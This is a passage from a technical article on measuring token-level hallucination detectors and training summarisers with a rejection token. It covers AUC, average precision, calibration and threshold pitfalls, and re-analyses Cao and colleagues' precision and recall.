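| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | How much does the detector catch if users will accept this many false alarms? | Performance at any other rate |
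| Correlation with soft labels | Do scores rise with the share of annotators who marked the text? | Whether the annotators were right |
| Calibration | Of the tokens scored 0.8, are about 80% hallucinated? | Whether the detector can tell tokens apart |

Average precision is the mean of the precisions measured at each hallucinated token, going down the list from the highest score. With the short marks, those precisions are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, so the average precision is 0.95. In the longer text with 110 sound tokens, ten false alarms score above "19" and the average precision falls to 0.82. This sensitivity to the base rate is useful within one dataset. On RAGTruth, where 5.6% of words are hallucinated, Itkin's detector had an AUC of 0.84 but an average precision of only 0.28.

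Comparing average precision between datasets can be misleading because a detector that scores at random has an average precision about equal to the base rate. *CORTEX* includes a baseline that scores each token by how improbable it is under a language model. Using Llama, this baseline does no better than chance on RAGTruth (AUC 0.47) or HalluRAG (AUC 0.50), yet its average precision is 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.26 on HalluRAG. The CORTEX detector itself, using Qwen, has a higher AUC on RAGTruth (0.94 against 0.84) but a higher average precision on HalluRAG (0.75 against 0.59).

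F1 has the same weakness. A detector that flags every token has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). Itkin trained a detector on RAGTruth and tested it on both RAGTruth and PsiloQA, a dataset in which 53% of tokens are hallucinated. Its F1 of 0.26 on RAGTruth is a better result than its 0.71 on PsiloQA, because flagging every token would give 0.11 on RAGTruth and 0.69 on PsiloQA.

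Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closest to what a user would notice, and it can differ between detectors with the same AUC. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues tested plain entropy and semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies when a model answers repeatedly. Both had an AUC of 0.71, but at a 10% false positive rate, semantic entropy caught 39% of hallucinated entities and plain entropy caught 30%.

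AUC also penalises detectors that answer only yes or no. If the invented detector reported its four flags without scores, its AUC with the short marks would drop from 0.98 to 0.83, because tokens with the same answer tie and a tie counts as half. This affects Min and colleagues' comparison of TokenHD with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that they prompted to list the errors in a solution. On Math-500, o4-mini had the higher F1 (71% against 65%) but the lower AUC (0.85 against 0.89). Min and colleagues regard graded scores as an advantage of TokenHD, and they are useful for sorting tokens by risk. F1 is the more relevant measure for someone who just wants the errors underlined.

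Correlation with soft labels gives a detector credit for intermediate scores on tokens that annotators disagree about. Suppose three annotators read the bridge summary, and two make the short marks while one makes the long marks. The soft label is 1 for the year and the name, 0.33 for "opened", "in", "designed" and "by", and 0 elsewhere. The detector's rank correlation with these labels is 0.81. Its intermediate scores for "designed" and "by" raise this correlation but earn no credit under token F1 with a threshold of 0.5.

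### When a score is not a probability

Dividing every score in the example by ten would not change AUC, average precision or rank correlation, since all three depend only on the order of the scores. But the detector would then flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5. The division would harm calibration, which Chow's rule for declining depends on.

Common training methods spoil calibration on purpose. Because hallucinated tokens are rare, a detector can do well in training by giving everything a low score. To prevent this, Itkin multiplied the training penalty on hallucinated tokens by the ratio of sound to hallucinated ones, about 17 on RAGTruth. If a token's true probability of being hallucinated is q and the weight is α, the score that minimises the penalty is

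s = αq / (αq + 1 − q).

With α = 17, a token with a 5.6% true probability of being hallucinated should score 0.5, and one with a 50% probability should score 0.94. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags every token whose risk is above average. This probably explains much of the low F1, and Itkin names a badly placed threshold as one cause. The weighting does little harm to the ranking, and anyone who knows α can invert the formula to recover q.

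Distorting the scores leaves AUC unchanged only if every score is distorted in the same way. One of Itkin's models adds a layer that scores whole sequences of labels, so converting its raw output for a single token into a probability takes a further calculation that accounts for the neighbouring labels. Using the raw output gave an AUC of 0.67, while using the calculated probabilities gave 0.85 with the same type of model.

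### Texts with no error

If a text contains no hallucination and the detector flags nothing, IoU is 0/0. Lee and Yu (2025), in *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, treat this as perfect agreement and set IoU to 1. The convention is reasonable, but it means a text with no hallucination can only score 1 or 0. If the bridge summary had been correct throughout, flagging "Leeds" alone would have scored 0, the same as flagging the whole sentence.

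A detector that never flags anything scores an IoU of 1 on every sound text and 0 on every faulty one, so its mean IoU equals the share of sound texts. If 90 of 100 texts are sound, it averages 0.90. A detector that reaches an IoU of 0.6 on the ten faulty texts but raises false alarms on 27 of the sound ones averages only 0.69.

A detector that flags everything has an IoU of 0 on sound texts, and on faulty texts its IoU is the share of the text that annotators marked. For the 65-character bridge summary, that share is 0.20 with the short marks and 0.54 with the long ones. The invented detector's IoU with the long marks was 0.28, so flagging the whole sentence scores almost twice as high.

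Mu-SHROOM's organisers supplied two baselines, one that flags nothing and one that flags everything. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports that flagging nothing was among the worst approaches in every language, which implies that few of the answers were free of marks. Flagging everything had a slightly higher IoU but almost no correlation with the soft labels, as expected when every character gets the same score. A system that beats the flag-everything baseline by a few points of IoU may have learned little more than that annotators mark a lot of the text.

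Min and colleagues score faulty and sound solutions separately. On faulty solutions they compute token F1, and on sound solutions they report the percentage of tokens that the detector does not flag. A detector that flags nothing is easy to spot because it would score 0 and 100. The smallest model they used was close to this before training, scoring 10 and 99 on Math-500. After training it scored 64 and 95. To compare training methods, they adjust the detectors so that all of them score about 96 on sound solutions, then compare F1 on the faulty ones. This is much like comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate.

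The score for sound solutions can still make a detector look better than it is. The largest TokenHD correctly leaves 98.7% of the tokens in these solutions unflagged, so it flags six or seven tokens on average in a 500-token solution. If those flags fell at random, nearly every sound solution would contain at least one. If they clustered, a few solutions would have many flags and the rest would have none. The score would be the same in both cases, but users would have very different experiences with the detector.

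Sorting solutions into faulty and sound also leaves out those with a wrong final answer but no marked error. Two models, GPT-5 and o3, marked the errors. A solution counts as faulty if they marked any, and as sound if they marked none and its final answer is correct. Errors that two strong models miss are likely to be among the hardest for a detector too.

### Setting the threshold

A researcher who sees the labels before choosing a threshold can always pick one that makes the detector look good. With the short marks, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 also flags the token "19" and raises F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. This fits the threshold to one sentence without improving the detector. In the next sentence, a sound token may score 0.35 and be wrongly flagged.

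The best threshold also depends on how the annotators mark text. For the long marks it is about 0.08, with an F1 of 0.94. With the short marks, that threshold gives an F1 of 0.62, which is worse than the result with the original threshold of 0.5. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold on separate texts, marked under the same guidelines as the test set, and then keep it fixed. The same applies to recall at a 10% false positive rate, because researchers usually use the test labels to find the threshold that gives that rate. A user who sets the threshold on earlier text may get a false positive rate of 7% or 14% instead.

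Some detectors are less sensitive to the choice of threshold. Min and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, then moved the thresholds for labels and scores one at a time to 0.45 and 0.55. F1 on faulty solutions changed by at most 1.7 points on four benchmarks and 3.4 on a fifth, which covers finance. They did not test the much larger shifts that new annotators or a new base rate might require. Lee and Yu tried four thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 in nine languages and found that IoU was fairly steady in most of them but varied more in Arabic and Finnish.

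Picking the best of several systems by their test scores inflates results in the same way. Hong and colleagues correctly tuned their methods on Mu-SHROOM's validation set, but then ran six versions in all 14 languages and selected the best three to discuss. The validation set covers only ten languages, so at least some of that comparison used test data, and the selected versions' scores are probably a little high.

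### Counting documents instead of tokens

Tokens in the same text share a topic, a source and often an error, so they are far from independent, and even a test set with half a million tokens may not be large enough to settle a comparison. Itkin found that a word in RAGTruth is hallucinated 90.2% of the time if the previous word is, and 0.6% of the time if it isn't.

The difference between those two figures, 0.902 − 0.006 = 0.896, is the correlation between neighbouring labels. For a long chain of labels with that correlation, the variance of the measured base rate is (1 + 0.896)/(1 − 0.896), or about 18 times what it would be for independent tokens. A thousand tokens therefore estimate the base rate about as precisely as 55 independent ones, and an error bar that ignores this is too narrow by a factor of more than four. The true factor is probably larger, because some documents also contain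 many more errors than others. Itkin acknowledges that treating tokens as independent inflates the sample size, and reports an AUC of 0.795 by example and 0.840 by token.

A standard remedy is to resample whole documents. From a test set of 500 documents, a researcher draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score from all their tokens. The researcher repeats this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as an interval. Mu-SHROOM's organisers used 100,000 resamplings to estimate how secure each team's rank was. In RAGTruth, six models responded to the same prompts, so a researcher should draw each prompt together with all six responses.

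Error bars from repeated training don't show how much a score depends on the choice of test documents. Itkin's AUC of 0.840 has a standard deviation of 0.007 over ten training runs, all tested on the same 2,700 responses. The small spread means that retraining the detector would give nearly the same score on those responses. Estimating how much the score would change on another 2,700 requires resampling the documents or collecting new ones.

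## Training a summariser to reject tokens

Cao and colleagues trained BART to reject unsupported words without human labels. They used XSum, the same articles and summaries from which an ordinary BART learns to invent funding amounts. They assumed that words with no basis in the source are hard to predict, so a model has a high loss on them. Other researchers had already used this assumption to clean training data.

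The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Because the loss has no upper limit, a few unpredictable tokens can affect training more than many easy ones.

### Dropping high-loss text

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, classified 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news text paired with headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline has Microsoft releasing an upgrade on "Thursday", a day the text doesn't mention. Headlines with missing facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained facts missing from the text.

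Their remedy, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train on all the data in the ordinary way for a while. Early losses say little about which examples are bad, and even a headline with an invented fact can teach a model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that a chosen fraction c of them exceed.
3. Continue training, but ignore every example with a loss above the cutoff.

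Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 and sampled only from the model's more probable headlines. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Their model's headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Human-written headlines averaged 3.63, which makes sense because many of them add facts that aren't in the article.

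Dropping a whole summary because of one unsupported word also discards its supported words. This is a serious problem on XSum, where by one estimate about 70% of the training summaries contain hallucinated content. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) dropped individual high-loss tokens instead. In one example, an article describes a suspect package at a politician's office. The model soon learned to predict "package" in the reference summary with high confidence, but learned the unsupported word "Party" later and less confidently.

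Cao and colleagues object to dropping either whole examples or individual tokens. Dropping examples shrinks the training set and leads the model to copy more from the source. Dropping tokens leaves the model with no training on what to do at those positions, such as after "has been awarded £", where it still has to write a number.

Another weakness of all three methods is that they assume unsupported tokens have a higher loss than supported ones, which isn't always true. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, measured the loss on supported and unsupported entities in five datasets, counting an entity as unsupported if it didn't appear in the source. After one pass of training, unsupported entities had the higher average loss in four datasets. In summaries of medical research, for example, their average was 1.59, compared with 0.33 for supported entities.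 On XSum, unsupported entities had the lower average, at 0.95 compared with 1.35 for supported ones.

Flores and Cohan's result raises doubts about the method of Cao and colleagues, who trained on XSum and applied their loss to entities. Part of the result may come from the setup, because Flores and Cohan started with a BART model already trained on XSum, which may have memorised some of the summaries. Many unsupported entities are also easy to guess, such as "Jean-Claude" before "Juncker". A method that relies on high loss will miss these entities, as well as false ones that are predictable.

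### Abstaining on confusing images

The idea of rejecting noisy examples instead of dropping them comes from image classification. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019), Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave a classifier an extra output for abstaining. When the classifier can't predict an image's label, it can lower its loss by moving probability to this output, although the loss includes a penalty for abstaining.

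In one experiment, 10% of the training images had random labels and an added smudge. An ordinary classifier's test accuracy fell from over 82% to under 75%. The abstaining classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, including new ones in the test set, and rarely abstained on others. In a harder experiment, every picture of a monkey had a random label. The abstaining classifier then abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. An ordinary classifier labelled many of them with more than 90% confidence, usually wrongly.

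These experiments show the advantage of learning to reject data over dropping it. A classifier trained without the smudged images would not learn to reject new ones. For a summariser, the equivalent of a smudge is a sentence that needs an amount when the article doesn't give one.

### The loss at one position

Cao and colleagues adapted this loss by treating each token in the vocabulary as a class and adding one rejection class. At a single position, the loss is

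−(1 − r) · log(p / (1 − r)) − α · log(1 − r),

where r is the rejection probability, p is the probability of the reference token and α is the price of rejecting.

The probabilities of all the words and the rejection class add up to 1, so those of the words alone add up to 1 − r. Dividing p by 1 − r gives q, the reference token's share of the probability left for words. The first term is therefore the ordinary loss, −log q, multiplied by 1 − r, and it shrinks as r rises. The second term is the penalty for rejecting, which is zero when r is 0 and grows without limit as r approaches 1. If r is 0, the whole expression becomes the ordinary loss.

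Suppose the model assigns equal probability to twenty amounts, one of which is the amount in the reference. Then q is 0.05 and the ordinary loss is 3.00. The table shows how the total loss changes with r when α is 1. The last column shows the same for two equally likely names, where the ordinary loss is 0.69.

| r | First term, twenty amounts | Charge for rejecting | Total, twenty amounts | Total, two names |
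|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.33 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 2.10 | 1.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 4.61 | 4.64 | 4.61 |

A rejection probability of 0.67 gives the lowest total in the table for the amounts, but any rejection increases the loss for the names. The multiplier 1 − r also reduces how much the model learns from the position about choosing between words. At r = 0.67, the reference amount has a third of its usual influence, whereas loss truncation would give it either full influence or none.

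Cao and colleagues made two further choices. They fixed r at 0 for an initial period so that the model could first learn the easy patterns. Without this, nearly every token would have a high loss at the start and the model could reject them all. (They report a warm-up of 500 steps out of 20,000, but in their training command that number sets the learning rate, so the period without rejection may have been different.)

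Cao, Dong and colleagues also applied the rejection loss only to entity tokens and kept the ordinary loss elsewhere. In *rej-summ*, the code for the method, they explain that uncertainty about most tokens includes uncertainty about how to phrase the summary, while uncertainty about entities mainly concerns facts. Restricting the rejection loss to entities deals with words like "Plans" and "Details", which have high entropy for harmless reasons. It also means the method needs a file marking the entities in every training summary, although the paper describes the method as requiring no preprocessing.

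### The ideal rejection probability

The best value of r at a position follows from the loss in a few lines, although Cao and colleagues don't derive it. Suppose that many training articles lead to the same position and that their reference summaries continue in different ways. Let H be the average of −log q over those references. The average loss is then

(1 − r) · H − α · log(1 − r).

As r increases, this changes at a rate of −H + α/(1 − r). The rate is zero when 1 − r = α/H. If H is greater than α, the loss is therefore lowest at

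r = 1 − α/H.

If H is α or less, the rate is never negative, so the best choice is r = 0. The model can also lower H by improving q. The best q matches how often each token comes next in the references, and H is then the entropy of the next token.

| Possible continuations | H | Ideal r, α = 1 | Ideal r, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely names | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Four sums with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.22 | 0 |
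| Ten equally likely amounts | 2.30 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Twenty equally likely amounts | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A hundred equally likely amounts | 4.61 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The rule resembles Chow's, with α in place of the penalty for declining and entropy in place of the chance of being wrong, but it gives a graded value instead of a yes or no. A model that always outputs its most probable entry will write the rejection marker only if r is larger than the probability of every word. For the four sums in the table, r is 0.22, but the most probable sum has a probability of 0.78 × 0.4 = 0.31, so the model would write that sum.

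### What follows from the formula

In the ideal case, the rejection probability depends only on entropy. It ranks positions in the same order as entropy does, except that all positions with entropy below α score 0. The loss does not distinguish missing support from other sources of uncertainty; only the restriction to entities does.

If a trained model's word probabilities are overconfident, its loss on the references will be higher than its entropy, and the rejection class can learn to respond to that loss. The smudge experiment shows that such a class can learn which features accompany unreliable labels. Cao and colleagues didn't compare their rejection probabilities with the same model's entropy, so it isn't clear how much the extra class adds beyond entropy.

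This training does not teach the summariser to reject confident errors. Suppose that in articles of a certain kind, the references give one name 95% of the time and five other names 1% each. Then H is 0.28, and the ideal r is 0 at α = 1, so the model will write the common name every time and be wrong in one article out of twenty. Methods that train abstention on a model's own confidence share this weakness. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained models to abstain on factual questions using their token probabilities, and found no detectable difference from training on correctness labels. The chief limitation it reports is that models can be confident about wrong facts.

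The opposite mistake is rejecting content that the source supports. If an article names five councillors and a summary could equally well begin with any of them, H is 1.61 and the ideal r is 0.38, even though none of the names would be an error. Cao and colleagues raise a different case, in which the summariser has to do arithmetic on figures in the article. The article fully supports the answer, but a model that can't calculate it will have a high loss. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method might reject such content instead of learning it, but they did not test this. The concern is real because the multiplier 1 − r means that rejecting a token also weakens the training that could make it predictable.

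The ideal r also depends on how the tokeniser splits an amount. If each of the twenty amounts is a single token, the ideal r is 0.67. If each amount is two tokens, with four equally likely first tokens and five equally likely second tokens after each, the entropies are 1.39 and 1.61, and the ideal r is 0.28 at the first token and 0.38 at the second. The total uncertainty about the amount is the same, but it is divided between two positions, so the ideal r is lower at each.

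Cao and colleagues confirmed on labelled entities that raising α makes the summariser reject both supported and unsupported entities less often. No value of α limits rejection to the unsupported ones.

All of this assumes that the references stay unpredictable during training, but a large network can eventually memorise them. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that with a fixed α, long enough training drives the abstention rate to either 0 or 1. In the smudge experiment with fixed α, abstention dropped sharply as the classifier began to memorise the random labels. They started α low and raised it gradually, which prevented the classifier from rejecting everything but didn't stop memorisation. Cao and colleagues kept α at 1. Their released command makes at most three passes through XSum, compared with 200 for the image classifiers, so memorisation was probably a smaller problem.

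### Penalising rejection during decoding

A summary containing a rejection marker isn't much use to a reader. When producing final summaries, Cao and colleagues therefore prevent the model from writing the marker and use r to choose between candidates. The score of a summary y is

log p(y | x) − λ · (average over its tokens of log(1 / (1 − r))),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model divides each word's probability by 1 − r first, so that the words' probabilities still add up to 1.

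Suppose beam search has two 20-token candidates. The first includes a funding amount and has a log-probability of −9.0, with r = 0.67 at the amount and 0 elsewhere. The second omits the amount and has a log-probability of −9.2, with r = 0 throughout. The rejected position adds log(1/0.33), or 1.1, to the first candidate's penalty, which is 0.055 when averaged over 20 tokens. With λ = 2, the first candidate scores −9.11 and still ranks above the second, but with λ = 5 it scores −9.27 and ranks below it.

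Under this formula, averaging makes the penalty so small that it can only change the choice between candidates with similar probabilities. The formula may not describe what the code did, though. Cao and colleagues call this version the "sum regularizer" and compare it with one that counts only the most strongly rejected token. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the version using the largest value should have had the stronger effect at the same λ, but in their results its effect was weaker. Summing without dividing would explain this. With λ = 5, the score of the candidate with the amount would then fall by about 5.5, and that candidate would be chosen only if it were about 240 times as probable as the other.

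Either way, the penalty can't help the model choose between £3.5m and £1.3m, because r is the same for both at the position where the amount begins. It can only favour a sentence that doesn't need an amount, and only if such a sentence is among the candidates. This fits what Cao and colleagues found when they varied the number of partial summaries that beam search keeps. With one, their model had almost the same error rate as ordinary BART. The error rate fell quickly as they kept more, up to 32.

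For the Manchester article, the penalised model wrote only that details of a new research centre at the university had been revealed. This summary omits the invented sum, but it also omits the fact, supported by the article, that the centre has received funding.

### Automatic scores

Cao and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 XSum articles. FactCC and DAE are classifiers that judge whether a summary sentence is faithful to its source, and the table gives the percentage that pass. FactCC was trained on artificially created errors, and DAE on errors that people marked in real summaries. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the journalist's summary. New bigrams are pairs of neighbouring words that don't occur in the article, so a low figure means more copying.

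| Model | FactCC | DAE | ROUGE-1 | New bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 22.8% | 34.6% | 45.1 | 74.5% |
| Loss truncation, whole summaries (c = 0.7) | 25.5% | 38.8% | 42.7 | 73.2% |
| Loss truncation, tokens (c = 0.7) | 27.2% | 41.7% | 35.5 | 71.3% |
| Rejection loss alone | 26.1% | 39.1% | 45.1 | 75.6% |
| Rejection loss, λ = 2 | 29.3% | 42.6% | 43.4 | 76.2% |
| Rejection loss, λ = 5 | 32.3% | 43.4% | 41.4 | 76.9% |

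The rejection loss alone raises FactCC by 3.3 points and DAE by 4.5 without lowering ROUGE-1. Loss truncation achieves similar gains, but with lower ROUGE and more copying. With λ = 5, the total gain is 9.5 points on FactCC and 8.8 on DAE, but ROUGE-1 falls by 3.7 points. Even then, about two thirds of the summaries are unfaithful according to FactCC.

Cao and colleagues attribute the fall in ROUGE to more abstract wording, since the average length stayed at about 18 words. They also point out that ROUGE can reward hallucination, because a sentence with an invented sum of money shares more words with a reference about funding than a sentence that avoids the subject. The criticism is fair, but the faithfulness classifiers don't penalise a summary for leaving out the main point, so a model can improve its FactCC score by becoming vague. The Manchester summary suggests that some of the gain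 comes from this.

An earlier method from Cao's group did better on one measure. An automatic detector classified 7.5% of the entities in its summaries as non-factual, compared with 10.8% for the rejection loss with λ = 5. But the earlier method was trained using rewards from the same detector, which gave it an advantage on that test.

Restricting the rejection loss to entities also means that it doesn't address other errors. One article describes a woman accused of killing a child but doesn't give the child's age or sex. Ordinary BART and the loss-truncated model both wrote that she had murdered "her two-year-old daughter". The rejection model avoided this error but wrote that she had been "remanded in custody after a judge granted her bail". According to the article, the judge remanded her on bail. "Custody" isn't an entity, so the rejection loss would not normally apply to it.

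### What people preferred

Cao and colleagues also asked people to compare summaries of 150 randomly chosen articles, using λ = 2. The annotators saw two summaries in random order and chose the more faithful one, or said both were equally factual or equally non-factual. The researchers excluded pairs that shared more than 70% of their words, to avoid comparing near-identical summaries.

| Compared with | Rejection model more faithful | Other model more faithful | Equally factual | Equally non-factual |
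|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 39.3% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Token-level loss truncation (c = 0.5) | 32.0% | 26.0% | 22.7% | 19.3% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that people preferred their model to both baselines, but the evidence is much stronger for the comparison with ordinary BART than for the one with loss truncation. Against ordinary BART, the percentages correspond to 59 wins and 35 losses. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Against loss truncation, there were 48 wins and 39 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time between equally good models.

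Three annotators judged a shared set of 50 items, and their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.309. On average, 63.3% of the annotators chose the most common answer for an item. Cao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the tie options. When both summaries contained errors, some annotators picked the one with fewer errors and others called them equally non-factual. On the items where all three annotators picked a winner, kappa was 0.615.

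The higher agreement figure leaves out every item that anyone judged a tie, so it doesn't measure how reliable the full comparison was. About four in ten judgements in the main comparison were ties. The lead over BART still counts as evidence despite the low agreement, because random disagreement tends to shrink a real lead. But the low agreement makes the small lead over loss truncation even harder to interpret.

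### Later uses

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) extended the decoding penalty from summarisation to question answering, where a model has no source document and has to rely on what it learned in training. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes their method, SEAL, which adds a rejection marker to three language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. SEAL penalises candidate answers with the same formula that Cao and colleagues used, with λ = 1.

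SEAL instead moves part of the training target to the marker when the reference token isn't the model's top choice. The share is 0.5 × (1 − p/p_max), where p is the probability of the reference token and p_max is the highest token probability. If the reference token has a probability of 0.05 and the top token has 0.40, the share is 0.44. If twenty amounts are all equally likely and the marker still has a low probability, the share is 0, whichever amount the reference gives. Cao and colleagues' loss would lead to a rejection probability of 0.67 in that case, so the two markers can respond very differently to the same uncertainty.

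On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 67.0% before fine-tuning, 64.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.5% with SEAL. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the corresponding scores were 33.2%, 32.3% and 39.0%. SEAL therefore recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning lost on TriviaQA, and it improved on the original model on PopQA. Some of SEAL's gain may come from its search, which kept eight partial answers at each step, while the methods it was compared with kept one.

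Other researchers have avoided token-level rejection losses. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) argues that a new rejection loss could damage a pretrained model's ability to predict the next token, and instead uses the model's ordinary loss to train it to express confidence. Cao and colleagues' ROUGE-1 score did not change, which is some evidence against such damage, but only for one model on one-sentence news summaries. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) argues that rejecting token by token forces a trade-off between accuracy and refusal. Its method estimates how well a model knows the answer to each training question and teaches the model to express doubt about the whole answer.

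## Comparing rejections with human labels: a worked check

Faithfulness scores and reader preferences apply to whole summaries, so they can't show whether a summariser rejects the right words. Cao and colleagues therefore compared their model's rejections with XENT's labels for supported entities, factual hallucinations and non-factual entities. They report a recall of 77.6%, the share of non-factual entities that the model rejects. They also write that their training lets a summariser "precisely reject hallucinated tokens". The paper doesn't report precision, but it can be calculated from the results.

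### Five kinds of output

The test set has 240 summaries with 835 entities. For each entity, the model received the article and the part of BART's summary that comes before the entity, and wrote what came next. In the Manchester example, it continued from "The University of Manchester has been awarded". BART had written £3.5m at that point, which the annotators labelled non-factual. Cao and colleagues sorted the outputs into five kinds:

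- the same entity (£3.5m)
- a different entity that is false (£1.5m)
- a different entity that is true (£12.8m)
- a vaguer phrase with no entity ("a large amount of money")
- the rejection marker

They give the results as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Model's output | Supported (583) | Factual hallucination (118) | Non-factual (134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same entity | 477 | 76 | 23 |
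| Different entity, false | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Different entity, true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaguer phrase | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| Rejection marker | 76 | 30 | 104 |

(The first column adds up to 584 because the published percentages add up to 100.1%.)

The model never replaced a non-factual entity with a true one, so the £12.8m outcome is only hypothetical. Of the 30 non-factual entities it failed to reject, 23 were cases where it repeated BART's hallucinated entity, the kind of confident error that the rejection loss can't train a model to avoid. In six others it wrote something vaguer, which counts as a miss for a detector but would do no harm in a summary.

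### One detector, two verdicts

The model rejected 76 + 30 + 104 = 210 entities. If the target is non-factual content, 104 of these rejections are correct, so precision is 104/210, or 49.5%. If the target is unsupported content, the 30 rejected factual hallucinations also count as correct, and precision rises to 134/210, or 63.8%. But the 88 factual hallucinations that the model accepted also count as misses, so recall falls to 134/252, or 53.2%.

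| Target | Base rate | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 16.0% | 49.5% | 77.6% | 15.1% | 0.60 |
| Unsupported | 30.2% | 63.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% | 0.58 |
| Non-factual, leaving out factual hallucinations | 18.7% | 57.8% | 77.6% | 13.0% | 0.66 |

The last row suits a reader who doesn't mind whether the model rejects a true addition such as "Jean-Claude". The first two rows have nearly the same F1, but the detector is useful for different things in each. Someone looking for false statements would find most of them but would also have to check an equal number of false alarms, while someone who needs every unsupported detail flagged would miss nearly half.

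The method rejected non-factual entities three times as often as factual hallucinations. In principle it should find unsupported content whether or not it is true, since its premise is that a model can't predict what the article doesn't support. The difference is probably because true additions are often easy to predict, which may also be why Flores and Cohan found no higher average loss on unsupported entities in XSum.

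The rejection class looks worse on accuracy, the share of all entities that a detector classifies correctly. With non-factual content as the target, it correctly classifies 104 non-factual and 595 factual entities, or 83.7% of the total. A detector that never flagged anything would score 84.0% while finding none of the 134 non-factual entities, so the comparison mainly shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure. Still, the 106 false alarms are enough to cancel the accuracy gained from the 104 correct detections.

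### A higher price for rejecting

Cao and colleagues also tested a model trained with the rejection penalty, α, raised from 1 to 2. It rejected 68.7% of non-factual entities (92) and 6.8% of factual ones (48).

| | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual entities rejected | 104 of 134 | 92 of 134 |
| Factual entities rejected | 106 of 701 | 48 of 701 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 65.7% |
| Recall | 77.6% | 68.7% |
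| F1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 89.2% |

The higher α removes 58 false alarms but loses 12 correct rejections, a ratio of about five to one. That is a good tradeoff for most uses, so it is a little surprising that the paper's main results use α = 1. One possible reason is that the decoding penalty requires only a graded signal, and a false alarm during decoding only lowers a candidate's score.

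The α = 2 results give only bounds on precision and recall for unsupported content, because the paper doesn't divide the 48 factual entities into supported ones and factual hallucinations. Precision is at least 92/140, or 65.7%, because the 92 non-factual entities are all unsupported. Recall is at most 140/252, or 56%, which would require all 48 factual entities to be hallucinations.

### How far the figures carry

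The 77.6% figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only 134 non-factual entities. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 84%, and the interval for the 49.5% precision runs from 43% to 56%. Both intervals treat entities as independent, but there are about 3.5 entities per summary, so the true intervals are probably wider.

Precision would also be lower for a summariser that hallucinates less than BART. The next table shows each detector's precision at lower base rates of non-factual entities, with its recall and false positive rate held fixed.

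| Base rate | Precision, α = 1 | Precision, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (XENT) | 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 36% | 53% |
| 5% | 21% | 35% |
| 2% | 9% | 17% |

At a base rate of 2%, more than nine in ten rejections would be wrong with α = 1. The share could be even higher with a better summariser, which would probably make more plausible errors, and recall on those could be lower. But a summariser that added fewer true details would produce slightly fewer false alarms. If every factual entity were supported by its article, the false positive rate at α = 1 would be 13.0% instead of 15.1%, and precision at a 5% base rate would rise only from 21% to 24%.

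### What the design could hide

The entities in the test come from summaries written by ordinary BART rather than the rejection model, so the rejection model has to continue from text it might never have written. It has to continue after "has been awarded" even if it would have begun the sentence differently, and the preceding text may contain a hallucination it would have rejected. The results therefore describe how the model detects hallucinations in another model's text, and may not apply to its own summaries.

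Testing the model on its own text would require forbidding the rejection marker during generation, as Cao and colleagues do for final summaries. Otherwise, the text would contain only entities the model did not reject, so recall on them would be close to zero by construction. Researchers would also have to record where the marker would have been the top output and have annotators label the new entities. The remaining non-factual entities would tend to be ones to which the model assigned high probability, so recall would probably be below 77.6%.

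The test also counts a rejection only if the marker is the single most probable output. Let r be the rejection probability and q the top word's share of the probability left for words. The marker comes first when r is greater than (1 − r)q, which is the same as

r > q / (1 + q).

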